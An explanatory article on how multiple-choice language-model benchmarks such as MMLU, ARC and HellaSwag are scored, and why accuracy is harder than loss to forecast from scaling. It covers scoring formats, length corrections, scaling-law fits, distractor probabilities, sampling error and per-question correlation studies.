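# Multiple-choice benchmarks and the difficulty of forecasting accuracy from scaling

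## How multiple-choice benchmarks are scored and what a scaling forecast promises

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to measure a language model's knowledge. Each question lists a few options, one of which is correct; the wrong ones are called distractors. The best-known example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has 14,042 four-option test questions in 57 subjects. ARC contains grade-school science questions in an easy and a harder set, and in HellaSwag the model chooses which of four endings best continues a short description. The headline score for each benchmark is accuracy, the percentage of questions on which the model ranks the correct option highest.

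Developers want to know how a model will score before they pay to train it. They can forecast its average error in predicting text fairly well from much smaller models. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests is harder to forecast. It may stay at the level of guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climb, and it may stall or dip on the way. Much of this is due to how evaluators turn a model's probabilities into a chosen option.

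### One question, two formats

A language model takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Nothing in this output is a choice among options, so the evaluator has to write the question out as text and read a choice off the probabilities. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for such evaluations, set out the two usual ways of doing this with an ARC question about the Earth's core. In the letter format (MCF or MC in the literature) the prompt lists the options. Slightly reworded, it looks like this:

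```
Question: Which material makes up most of the Earth's core?
 A. basalt
 B. iron
 C. magma
 D. quartz
Answer:
```

The model processes this text once. The evaluator then looks up the probabilities of four possible next tokens, the letters A, B, C and D, and records the most probable one. If that is B, the answer counts as right. The scoring does not use the word "iron". Small details of layout matter because most tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, treat a letter after a space as a different token from the same letter at the start of a line. OLMES therefore puts a space before each letter in the list so that it matches the letter that follows "Answer:". Five solved examples usually precede the question to show the model what kind of reply to give.

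The cloze format (CF or RC) leaves the options out:

```
Question: Which material makes up most of the Earth's core?
Answer:
```

Here the evaluator appends "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" in turn and computes the probability of each as a continuation. If an option has several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given everything before it, and its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The option with the highest log-probability, usually after a correction for length, counts as the model's answer. OpenAI introduced this format with GPT-3 in 2020 because the model performed much better with it than with the letter format. However, the prompt never shows the distractors beside the correct answer, so an option such as "none of the above" makes no sense as a continuation.

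Both formats test the same fact about the Earth, but the letter format also requires the model to match each option to its letter. Weaker models that score above chance in the cloze format often score at chance in the letter format.

### Correcting for length and for familiarity

Every additional token multiplies an option's probability by a number below one, so a ranking by raw probability favours short options. Evaluators have used four rules, which Gu and colleagues write as follows for an option a and a question q:

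- no correction: ln P(a | q)
- by tokens: ln P(a | q) / number of tokens in a
- by characters: ln P(a | q) / number of characters in a
- by the answer's probability without the question: ln [ P(a | q) / P(a | u) ], where u is the bare prompt "Answer:"

The last rule, pointwise mutual information (PMI), corrects for how common an answer's wording is as well as for its length. A common word is likely to follow almost any text, so the rule divides the answer's probability given the question by its probability without the question. The ratio measures how much the question changed the answer's probability.

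The scoring rule can determine whether a model's answer counts as correct. The log-probabilities below are invented for illustration, and the character counts include the space before each word, as OLMES prescribes.

| Option | Log-probability after the question | Per character | Log-probability without the question | Difference (PMI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| basalt | −4.9 | −0.70 | −12.5 | 7.6 |
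| iron | −3.0 | −0.60 | −9.5 | 6.5 |
| magma | −3.3 | −0.55 | −10.6 | 7.3 |
| quartz | −5.6 | −0.80 | −11.9 | 6.3 |

With no correction, the evaluator records "iron", which is right. Dividing by the number of characters gives "magma". PMI gives "basalt", the word that is least probable without the question and whose probability rises by the largest factor when the question is added. Both corrections give wrong answers here because the options barely differ in length and the correct one is a common word. They are meant for benchmarks whose options range from a single word to a whole sentence.

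The best rule therefore has to be found by testing, and Gu and colleagues tried all four on 15 base models (models trained on general text but not tuned as assistants) with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Dividing by characters gave every model its best score on HellaSwag. PMI did so on OpenBookQA, a science test whose options, like those in ARC's harder set, tend to contain unexpected phrases, such as "Whirlpool bath" where "Bathtub" would be more natural. OLMES accordingly fixes one rule per benchmark, which lowered scores by at most about one percentage point on any benchmark compared with picking the best rule for each model afterwards.

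Papers that don't follow the standard still use different scoring rules. *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026) divides an answer's score by its number of tokens on HellaSwag and by its number of characters on ARC's easy set, without counting the added space. *SLORR* (2026) uses the length-corrected score where the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used software package, provides one, and the uncorrected score elsewhere. Two published cloze scores for the same benchmark may therefore have been calculated differently.

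### Loss and the law that forecasts it

Training adjusts a model to give more probability to the text that actually comes next. Loss measures this as the average negative log-probability the model gives the actual next token, so lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

Two numbers largely determine the loss of a given kind of model: its number of parameters N and the number of tokens D in its training text. Their product also gives the compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes, which is roughly 6 × N × D. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models, the largest of about 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with a scaling law of the form

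L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which no amount of training can remove because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the added loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the added loss from limited training. A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from a published figure and refitted the law. They found that the original optimiser had stopped too early, and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, each doubling of N removes about 21% of the size penalty at any model size, and this regularity makes extrapolation possible. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens has a predicted loss of 0.36 + 0.36 + 1.82, or about 2.53. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of Hoffmann and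 colleagues' Chinchilla model, the predicted loss is 0.08 + 0.08 + 1.82, or about 1.97. Training the larger model takes nearly 5,000 times as much compute.

The original constants also give 2.53 for the small model, but they give 1.92 for the large one. That 0.05 gap between the two fits is large when the whole remaining penalty is about 0.16. Fits that agree within the range of the experiments can diverge beyond it. Forecasting loss is the field's main success, and the law is still in wide use, as *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law's predictions got worse as the difference in compute between the fitted models and the predicted ones grew.

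### What a forecast of accuracy would be for

People who make decisions about models would rather have a forecast of benchmark accuracy than a forecast of loss. They can't tell from a predicted loss of 1.97 whether a model can answer questions about pharmacology, but accuracy on a benchmark comes closer to showing that.

Developers must make training decisions early, and those decisions are expensive to reverse. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, says that training the base model used over 90% of total compute. The developers therefore compared candidate training texts on small models, with at most 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. They then used the best texts to train models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on nearly 6 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) likewise describes a "scaling ladder" of parameter counts and data sizes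 that guided DeepSeek's large runs. Either procedure works only if what helps a small model also helps the large one at the tasks people care about.

Governments also use benchmark results to judge what models can do. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated DeepSeek V4 on a set of tests it had committed to in advance. CAISI found that on some tests the developer's report didn't include, the model was weaker than that report had suggested. Such an evaluation can begin only once the model exists, whereas a trustworthy forecast of accuracy would give a regulator, or a company's own safety staff, some idea of what a planned model will be able to do while there is still time to prepare.

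Expert judgement has been a poor substitute. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best MMLU score that any model would reach. Their average forecast was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. Hoffmann and colleagues reported in the spring of 2022 that Chinchilla scored 67.6%, passing the June 2023 forecast more than a year early.

### The puzzle

Unlike loss, accuracy has a floor set by chance. A model that knows nothing will still answer about 25% of four-option questions correctly, which is the chance level of MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. The chance level is 50% with two options and 20% with five. On 1,000 four-option questions, a pure guesser's score has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so small differences near the floor carry almost no information. *SLORR* dropped WinoGrande, a two-option test, from its experiments on small models because accuracy looked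 mostly random.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases from several model families in which performance, plotted against training compute, stays near chance and then rises well above it. One case was MMLU. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing on average over the subjects, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did far better. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the smaller models' curve.

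The definition doesn't specify how sudden the rise must be, and the MMLU data can hardly show how sudden it was. The models clearly above chance used 30 to 50 times as much compute as the models at chance, and accuracy may have jumped or climbed steadily in between. Either way, a flat stretch misleads forecasters. Even at their largest sizes, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did not score above chance on Word in Context, where the task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design trained with about five times Chinchilla's compute, later scored above chance.

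On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, Wei and colleagues found that loss on the correct answers fell with scale even among small models whose scores were still close to random. As they pointed out, this finding doesn't explain the later rise in accuracy or show at what scale to expect it. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, still describe performance on such tests as generally harder to predict from scale than loss. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether a rise visible only under right-or-wrong marking should count as emergence, which is a separate dispute about metrics.

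### Where evaluators read probabilities today

Scoring by probabilities is still used mainly in research on base models, where it takes little compute and doesn't require the model to follow instructions. The choice of format depends on how strong the model is. *Byte Language Models* (2026), which covers models of up to 3 billion parameters, uses cloze scoring throughout, and its largest models reach 37% to 39% on MMLU. The letter format becomes usable for models of 7 billion parameters and more, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it for ARC but uses cloze scoring for HellaSwag, where the options are already continuations of a text. OLMES runs both formats and keeps the better score. *OPEN-1B* (2026) follows that rule for most tests but saves computing time by running MMLU in the letter format only. In that format OLMo 2 1B, an Allen Institute model trained on 4 trillion tokens, scores 26.9%,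 barely above chance.

In their smallest experiments, the Olmo 3 developers replace accuracy with the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes, because this measure still changes while accuracy is stuck at chance. They use accuracy for the larger runs. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, also use probabilities. For example, *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) scores MMLU from the model's outputs for the four answer letters.

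Other evaluations now mark the model's written answer instead. A single paper can use both methods. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) scores MMLU by the likelihood of the answer choices, but on ARC's harder set it lets the model write up to eight tokens and marks the letter at the start. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three modes of use, two of which have the model write out a chain of reasoning before it replies. Scoring a model tuned for reasoning by the probability of "B" directly after "Answer:" would leave out the reasoning that its developers trained it to do, so it makes more sense to mark the answer at the end.

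The largest models have little room left to improve on the older tests. DeepSeek-V4's largest base model scores 90.1% on MMLU and 88.0% on HellaSwag. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports MMLU scores between 89% and 93% for its largest model and for the leading open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) of similar size. The average human expert scores 89.8%, according to an estimate cited by Hoffmann and colleagues. Some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the answer keys, and the Olmo 3 developers consider a test saturated when scores level off near its labelling error. There is therefore almost no further improvement in MMLU accuracy to forecast for the largest models. Forecasting remains difficult for developers who must choose a training recipe using small models that score near 25%, and for anyone predicting scores on newer tests where current models are still close to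 the floor.

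## What the scoring formulas imply on their own

A scaling law forecasts a model's average loss over a large body of text. The mark on a multiple-choice question depends on something much narrower, the probabilities of a handful of particular strings after that one question. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, set out the calculation that turns those probabilities into a mark as a chain:

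log p(Vocab) → p(Vocab) → p(Choices) → accuracy or Brier score

Here p(Vocab), the raw correct-answer probability, is the probability of the correct answer among everything the model could write next. The correct-choice probability, p(Choices), is the correct option's share of the total probability the model gives to the listed options. The chain holds exactly for the letter format and for cloze scoring without a length correction. Its consequences follow by arithmetic, without measuring any model.

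### From log-probability to a mark

The chain starts with the log-probability of the correct answer, which is the loss on that answer with the sign reversed. Exponentiating it gives the raw correct-answer probability. On a single question, each loss corresponds to exactly one probability, and a lower loss always means a higher probability. But two questions with losses of 1 and 5 have an average loss of 3 and an average raw probability of 0.19, while two questions with losses of 3 each have the same average loss and an average raw probability of 0.05. So even a perfect forecast of average loss on the correct answers doesn't determine their average probability.

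To get the correct-choice probability, the evaluator divides the raw probability of the correct option by T, the total raw probability of all the listed options. In logarithms:

−ln p(Choices) = loss on the correct answer + ln T

The correct-choice probability depends on the distractors, unlike the loss on the correct answer, but not on how probable the options were as a group. If the probability of every option doubles, the loss on the correct answer falls by 0.69 and the correct-choice probability doesn't change. For example, a model that learns that questions about the Earth's core tend to have materials as answers will raise the probabilities of "iron", "basalt", "magma" and "quartz" together. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to choose training text with small models, tracks the options' total probability, T, as a separate metric and suggests that it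 may reflect how much the model has seen of a test's subject area.

In the letter format, the effect can be even larger. Suppose a model at first gives the four letters a combined probability of 0.04, divided almost evenly. After it learns to put a letter after "Answer:", it gives them 0.96, still divided almost evenly. The loss on the correct letter falls from about 4.6 to about 1.4, even though the model is still guessing.

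Accuracy then keeps only the identity of the option with the largest share. A correct option that leads by a hair earns the same mark as one with a share of 0.99. The Brier score keeps the sizes. If p is the correct-choice probability and d₁, d₂ and so on are the distractors' shares, it is

Brier = (1 − p)² + d₁² + d₂² + …

A perfect answer scores 0, and a model that divides its probability evenly among four options scores 0.75.

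### How far the correct option's share determines the answer

Some values of p determine whether the answer is marked right, however the remaining probability is split among the distractors. If p is above 1/2, the distractors together have less than 1/2, so none of them can exceed the correct option and the answer is right. If there are K options and p is below 1/K, the K − 1 distractors together have more than (K − 1)/K, so at least one of them has more than 1/K and the answer is wrong.

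When a question has K options and the correct one has probability p between 1/K and 1/2, the mark depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the distractors. With two options, both bounds are 1/2, so p alone determines the mark, except in ties. The range between the bounds is 0.25 to 0.5 with four options and 0.1 to 0.5 with ten. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that p above 1/2 guarantees a correct answer, but they go too far in saying that any lower value carries little information about accuracy, because p below 1/K guarantees a wrong answer. Still, an uncertain model's p will often lie between the bounds.

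Inside the open range, the answer is right as long as the strongest distractor holds less than p/(1 − p) of the remaining probability:

| Correct-choice probability | Largest part of the remainder that one distractor can hold before the answer turns wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 43% |
| 0.35 | 54% |
| 0.40 | 67% |
| 0.45 | 82% |

If three distractors split the remaining probability evenly, each gets 33% of it. When the correct choice has probability 0.30, a mildly uneven split can make the answer wrong. At 0.45, the answer is wrong only if one distractor holds more than about 82% of the remainder.

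Suppose a model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.4, the value that Schaeffer and colleagues use to make the same point about raw probabilities. If each of three distractors has 0.2, the model answers correctly and its Brier score is 0.36 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.48. If one distractor has the whole 0.6, the model answers incorrectly and its Brier score is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72. A forecaster who predicted the 0.4 exactly would still not know which result to expect.

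The Brier score has no threshold, but it depends on the distractors. For a given p, it lies between K/(K − 1) × (1 − p)², when the distractors share the remainder evenly, and 2 × (1 − p)², when one distractor has all of it. With four options, the upper value is 1.5 times the lower. The Brier score can also disagree with accuracy. If the correct option has a share of 0.40 and the distractors have 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05, the answer is wrong and the Brier score is about 0.58. If the correct option has 0.26 and the distractors share the rest evenly, the answer is right but the Brier score is worse, at 0.73.

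### Lower loss, wrong answer

In this invented example, two models answer the same four-option question. The smaller one gives the correct option a raw probability of 0.02 and the distractors 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005. The larger one gives the correct option 0.05 and the distractors 0.08, 0.01 and 0.01.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.91 | 3.00 |
| Total probability of the four options | 0.05 | 0.15 |
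| Correct-choice probability | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Strongest distractor's share | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Margin | +0.29 | −0.47 |
| Answer | right | wrong |
| Brier score | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The larger model is clearly better on the measure that scaling laws forecast, because it gives the correct answer two and a half times the probability that the smaller model does. But it also gives one distractor more than five times the probability, enough that it now chooses that distractor. Its Brier score is about what it would get by giving all four options equal probability.

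The margin is the log-score of the correct option minus that of the strongest distractor, so the answer is right when the margin is positive. (Magnusson and colleagues use the same word for the difference between the two probabilities, which always has the same sign but a different size.) In the example, the correct option's log-probability rises by 0.92 and the distractor's by 1.67, so the margin falls by 0.75 from its initial 0.29 and becomes negative. If the probability of the larger model's strongest distractor later fell from 0.08 to 0.04 while the correct option's stayed at 0.05, the answer would become right with no change in the loss on the correct answer.

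Even when the log-probabilities of the correct answer and the strongest distractor change smoothly with compute, the score on the question jumps at the point where they cross, and small forecasting errors can shift the predicted crossing point a long way. Suppose the margin between them grows by 0.2 with every tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster predicts the correct answer's log-probability 0.1 too high and the distractor's 0.1 too low. Each error is small for a forecast of a loss of about 3, but together they overstate the margin by 0.2, so the forecaster expects the model to start answering correctly at a tenth of the compute it needs.

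Both the threshold and the division by T can make accuracy erratic. Researchers often attribute the problem to the threshold. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026), for instance, contrasts log-probabilities, which generally scale smoothly, with accuracy, which thresholding can make look erratic. But the division by T comes earlier in the chain, so changes in the distractors' probabilities can still affect a metric that has no threshold. Schaeffer and colleagues examined how much each matters in practice by measuring how closely each quantity in the chain follows compute.

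### The whole benchmark

A benchmark's accuracy is the share of its questions with a positive margin. That share depends on the average margin and also on how widely the margins vary. The simplest assumption is that they follow a normal distribution across questions, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

accuracy = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With σ = 1, the consequences of a forecast that is off by 0.3 look like this:

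| Average margin μ | Accuracy | Accuracy if μ is 0.3 higher |
|---|---|---|
| −0.67 | 25% | 36% |
| 0 | 50% | 62% |
| 1.28 | 90% | 94% |

Near μ = 0, the error shifts predicted accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The shift is smaller when accuracy is high, because few questions are still close to the threshold. Accuracy also depends on the spread. At μ = −1, doubling σ from 1 to 2 raises accuracy from 16% to 31%, and at μ = 1 it lowers accuracy from 84% to 69%. The normal curve is only a convenience, and the effect of an error depends on how many questions have margins near zero. If half the margins were near +3 and the other half near −3, accuracy would be 50%, as it is at μ = 0 under the normal curve, but an error of 0.3 in every margin would change almost nothing.

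Guessing corresponds to a negative average margin. Suppose a model knows none of the answers, so that the log-scores of the four options differ only because of their wording, and that these scores are independent and normal with standard deviation τ. The correct option's score is then no higher on average than any other, but the margin compares it with the highest of the other three, which on average lies 0.85τ above the mean. The margin therefore has a mean of −0.85τ and a standard deviation of 1.25τ, which gives an accuracy of Φ(−0.68), or 25%, as expected from guessing among four options.

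Now let the model learn something that adds δ to the correct option's log-score on every question. Accuracy becomes

Φ((δ − 0.85τ) / 1.25τ)

With τ = 1, a δ of 0.1 raises accuracy from 25% to about 27.5%, and reaching 50% takes a δ of 0.85. With τ = 3, a δ of 0.1 adds less than one percentage point. This is one way accuracy can stay flat for a long stretch without any sudden change inside the model. The model's knowledge grows steadily, but for a while the differences due to wording are much larger. Learning that raises the scores of all four options equally lowers the loss but does not change δ.

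More distractors should make the margin smaller, because the highest of many distractor scores tends to exceed the highest of a few. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that when the number of candidates on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, grew from 5 to 160, the average margin shrank in all three models and turned negative in two, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini, with or without length correction. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the arithmetical effect, because the models choose from a numbered list in the prompt, and a longer list may itself make the choice harder.

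The idea that the ratio of margin to spread governs accuracy also appears in research on compression, which shrinks trained models by removing parameters or storing them less precisely. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, reason that an answer survives as long as its margin exceeds the disturbance, so only the ratio of the two matters. They call this analysis exploratory. Tasks with smaller average margins failed earlier in every model they tested, and in six of seven models average margin predicted the order better than the original accuracy did. For single facts, margins correlated only weakly with survival (0.09 to 0.13). Compression differs from training with more compute, so this is at best indirect support, but it suggests that a task's average margin contains information that its accuracy does not.

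### When distractor fluctuations cancel

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that movements of probability among the distractors do not "average out" over a benchmark, because accuracy and the Brier score are non-linear. Even on one question, equal and opposite movements can affect accuracy differently. Suppose the correct option has probability 0.40 and the distractors have 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. If 0.10 moves from the first distractor to the second, the answer stays right. If 0.10 moves from the second to the first, the first distractor rises to 0.45 and the answer becomes wrong.

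Changes in individual answers cancel out more over many questions than this suggests. Some questions with small positive margins turn wrong while others with small negative margins turn right, and accuracy stays the same if the distribution of margins does. Suppose 200 of a test's 1,172 questions have margins so small that each is equally likely to end up right or wrong, independently of the others. The number of right answers among them would typically vary by about 7, or 0.6 percentage points of accuracy.

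Independent fluctuations can also change accuracy by widening the distribution of margins. If each margin shifts by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation s, accuracy becomes Φ(μ/√(σ² + s²)). With μ, σ and s all equal to 1, accuracy falls from 84% to 76%, although the average margin has not moved. It falls because more questions lie just above zero than just below it. At μ = 0, the gains and losses cancel exactly and accuracy stays at 50%.

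Movements shared across questions don't cancel. If a change in the training text makes popular misconceptions more probable, the strongest distractors on many questions may gain probability together. That lowers μ itself, and adding more questions of the same kind won't average out this effect.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that forecasting accuracy requires a prediction for every question, since the average probability on distractors is a poor guide to any single question. They are right about the average, but a forecaster who wants only the benchmark total could use the distribution of margins, especially near zero, instead of a prediction for each question. The formulas alone can't establish whether that distribution is easier to forecast than the individual margins.

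Evidence suggests that answers close to the threshold are the unstable ones. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) examines questions on which a model's choice flips when the options are reordered. Flips were concentrated where the two leading options were close in probability under the original order. In the median case, a randomly chosen question that flipped had a smaller gap than a randomly chosen stable one about 85% of the time. The pattern also held among questions that the model got wrong under every order, where a flip moves the choice from one distractor to another and doesn't change accuracy.

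One can also build a benchmark's accuracy up from separate curves for its questions. Truong and colleagues do this with item response theory, a method from human testing:

accuracy = average over questions j of S(dⱼ × (a × ln FLOP + b − zⱼ))

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, zⱼ is the difficulty of question j, and dⱼ is the steepness of its curve. The constants a and b describe how a model's ability grows with compute. Accuracy climbs steeply if all questions have similar difficulties, because their curves rise at similar amounts of compute, and slowly if the difficulties are spread out. The curves start at 0, although guessing already yields an accuracy of 1/K. As long as dⱼ and a are positive, the predicted chance of a right answer also never falls as compute grows, so the formula can only account for a case like the two-model example above as noise.

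### Sampling error and the chance floor

A benchmark is also a limited sample of the questions that its makers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as random draws from a much larger imaginary set. For right-or-wrong marks on n independent questions, the standard error is then

√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n)

At 30% accuracy on the 1,172 questions in ARC's harder test set, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 27% to 33%. At the same accuracy, the standard error is 0.4 points for MMLU as a whole, but 2.9 points for a subject of average size, since its 57 subjects average about 246 questions each.

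The formula understates the error when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage. When Miller corrected for this, the standard error tripled on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but grew by only about 10% on RACE-H, a multiple-choice reading test. Testing two models on the same questions reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores, because both tend to get the same questions wrong. If each model has a standard error of 1.3 points and their marks have a correlation of 0.5, the difference has a standard error of 1.3 points, compared with 1.8 if they had answered separate sets of questions.

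Always taking the most probable option adds to the noise. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the probability of the correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging these probabilities gives a score of 50% with a variance of 1/12 per question. Rounding each one to right or wrong also gives 50%, but the variance triples to 1/4. If the probabilities are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, their average is 67% while accuracy is 75%. So accuracy can differ from the average probability of the correct choice even with two options, where that probability determines the probability of the only wrong option.

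Sampling error does most harm near the chance level. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses a curve with an explicit floor c:

score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α × (ability − β)))

Here α is the steepness of the curve and β is its midpoint. Anyone who wants to infer ability from an observed score has to invert the curve:

ability = β + (1/α) × ln((score − c) / (1 − score))

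With c = 0.25, α = 1 and 1,172 questions, an observed score one standard error above a true score of 60% raises the inferred ability by 0.08. At a true score of 26%, an observation one standard error too high raises it by 0.84, about eleven times as much. An observed score one standard error below 26% is under 25%, where the logarithm is undefined and the curve gives no estimate of ability.

### Length-corrected scores

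Most cloze evaluations correct for length, so the simple chain no longer holds for them. Truong and colleagues, for example, correct the benchmark loss by bytes and the comparison between options by characters. Byte and character counts are nearly the same for plain English text, so the loss is essentially the correct option's score in that comparison. But the option that wins the comparison need not be the most probable one, as in the example of the Earth's core.

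Scoring per character can break the bounds at 1/K and 1/2. In an invented case with two options, the correct answer has 20 characters and a log-probability of −10, and the distractor has 5 characters and a log-probability of −4. The distractor is about 400 times more probable, so the correct-choice probability is 0.0025. But the correct answer scores −0.5 per character and the distractor scores −0.8, so the evaluator marks the answer right.

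They hold again if the evaluator also computes the shares from the corrected scores. Exponentiating −0.5 and −0.8 gives 0.61 and 0.45, so the correct option's share is 0.57. The formula Φ(μ/σ) also still applies if μ and σ describe margins between corrected scores. But the new shares are not probabilities of whole answers, and the correction brings them closer together. If two 20-character answers differ by 2 in log-probability, one is about seven times as probable as the other, and their shares are 0.88 and 0.12. Dividing by 20 reduces the gap to 0.1, and the shares become 0.52 and 0.48. With four options, many questions will then have shares close to 0.25, where p alone does not determine whether the question is scored as correct.

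You can't always tell from the name of one of these quantities which version a paper uses. Magnusson and colleagues distinguish the probability of the correct answer from its share of the total probability of all the options, and compute both per character unless they state otherwise. Truong and colleagues use the term "probability of the correct choice", but going by their appendix, they mean the length-corrected probability of the correct answer's text, not divided by the total for all the options.

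## Question-by-question measurements across model families

The formulas show that distractors can keep accuracy from tracking loss, but not how often this happens in real models. In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Schaeffer and colleagues measured this on five families of open models by scoring every question of twelve benchmarks separately.

### How closely each question's score follows compute

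Two of the families contain models of different sizes. For the other families, and for the largest Pythia model, Schaeffer and colleagues compared checkpoints, which are copies of a single model saved at different points in training.

| Family | Models or checkpoints compared |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 9 models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters |
| Pythia-12B | 8 checkpoints, from 2 million to 300 billion training tokens |
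| Cerebras-GPT | 7 models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter |
| OLMo 7B | 7 checkpoints, from 4 billion to 2.4 trillion tokens |
| INCITE 7B | 6 checkpoints, from 240 billion to 1 trillion tokens |
| LLM360 Amber (7B) | 13 checkpoints, from 0 to 1.26 trillion tokens |

The benchmarks include ARC, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, WinoGrande and MMLU, with each MMLU subject treated as a separate test. All evaluations used the default settings of the lm-evaluation-harness.

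For each benchmark question, Schaeffer and colleagues computed the correlation between the training compute of the models in a family and the log-probability each model gave the correct answer. The seven Cerebras-GPT models, for example, provide seven log-probabilities per question. Spearman's rank correlation, one of the three kinds they used, is 1 if every model with more compute gives a higher log-probability, and close to 0 if the log-probabilities are in no particular order. They used these correlations to find the share of a benchmark's questions on which log-probability follows compute closely, and repeated the analysis for each later quantity in the chain from log-probability to accuracy.

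On ARC's harder set, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 in every model family examined when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. The raw correct-answer probability gives the same rank correlations, because exponentiating doesn't change the order of the scores. With the correct-choice probability, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Switching from there to the Brier score changed little, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further.

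By this measure, most of the loss of predictability happens when the distractors enter the calculation, before answers are marked right or wrong. Using the Brier score doesn't help much because it also depends on the distractors.

The other benchmarks gave similar results. Schaeffer and colleagues claim a definite drop in correlation at two steps, from the raw to the correct-choice probability and from the Brier score to accuracy. They summarised the correlations for each benchmark and family in four ways, including the mean and the median, and found that this ordering held in at least 82.4% of cases with Pearson's correlation, 85.6% with Spearman's and 90.4% with Kendall's. INCITE was a slight outlier, which they suspect is because its training text contained benchmark questions. Its checkpoints also span only about a fourfold range of compute, much less than those of the other families.

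### What the correlations can show

A high correlation with compute doesn't guarantee a good forecast. If the correct-choice probability rises steadily from 0.25 to 0.30 over six models and then jumps to 0.90 in the seventh, its Spearman correlation with compute is 1, but a forecaster who had seen only the first six models would have missed the jump.

This comparison also puts accuracy at a disadvantage because each question is marked only right or wrong. If only the largest of seven models gets a question right, the Spearman correlation is 0.61, which is below 0.75 even though the marks never fall as the models get larger. The maximum with seven models is 0.87, reached when the change from wrong to right comes in the middle of the range. If every model gets a question right, the correlation is undefined because the mark never varies, even though no question is easier to forecast. Some of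 the drop from the Brier score to accuracy is therefore an effect of the method.

The drop from 90% to 40% is harder to dismiss because both quantities vary continuously. The 40% is still far above the roughly 2% of questions that would have a correlation above 0.75 if the scores of seven models came in random order.

Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the correlations using all the models in each family. They acknowledge that they didn't run a backtest, in which they would have fitted a forecast to only the smaller models and checked it against a larger one. They argue from the formulas that shifts among the distractors don't average out over a benchmark. They didn't compare forecasts of whole-benchmark accuracy made with and without information about the distractors, and they call the size of any improvement from that information an open question.

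Evidence at the level of whole tests is mixed. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) fitted curves from loss to multiple-choice error and found systematic errors in the predictions for HellaSwag and ARC's harder set. It attributes these partly to the fact that accuracy depends on the wrong answers. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* reports that an S-shaped function of the loss on the correct answer explained more than 40% of the variation in accuracy for 16 of 17 regions in one test and for 15 of 24 psychological experiments in another. But 40% is a low threshold, and the researchers had adjusted their tasks and prompts to make loss predict accuracy.

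### Right and wrong options rise together

Schaeffer and colleagues also plotted the raw probability of the correct option against that of the wrong ones, and the two tended to rise together as compute grew. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, had already seen this in OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They were looking for text that becomes less probable as models grow, and they expected the wrong options of multiple-choice questions to be an example, since most are factually false. But on 74 tasks from BIG-Bench, right and wrong options both became more probable in larger models. Sequences of random tokens did too, perhaps because larger models are better at picking up patterns in the preceding text.

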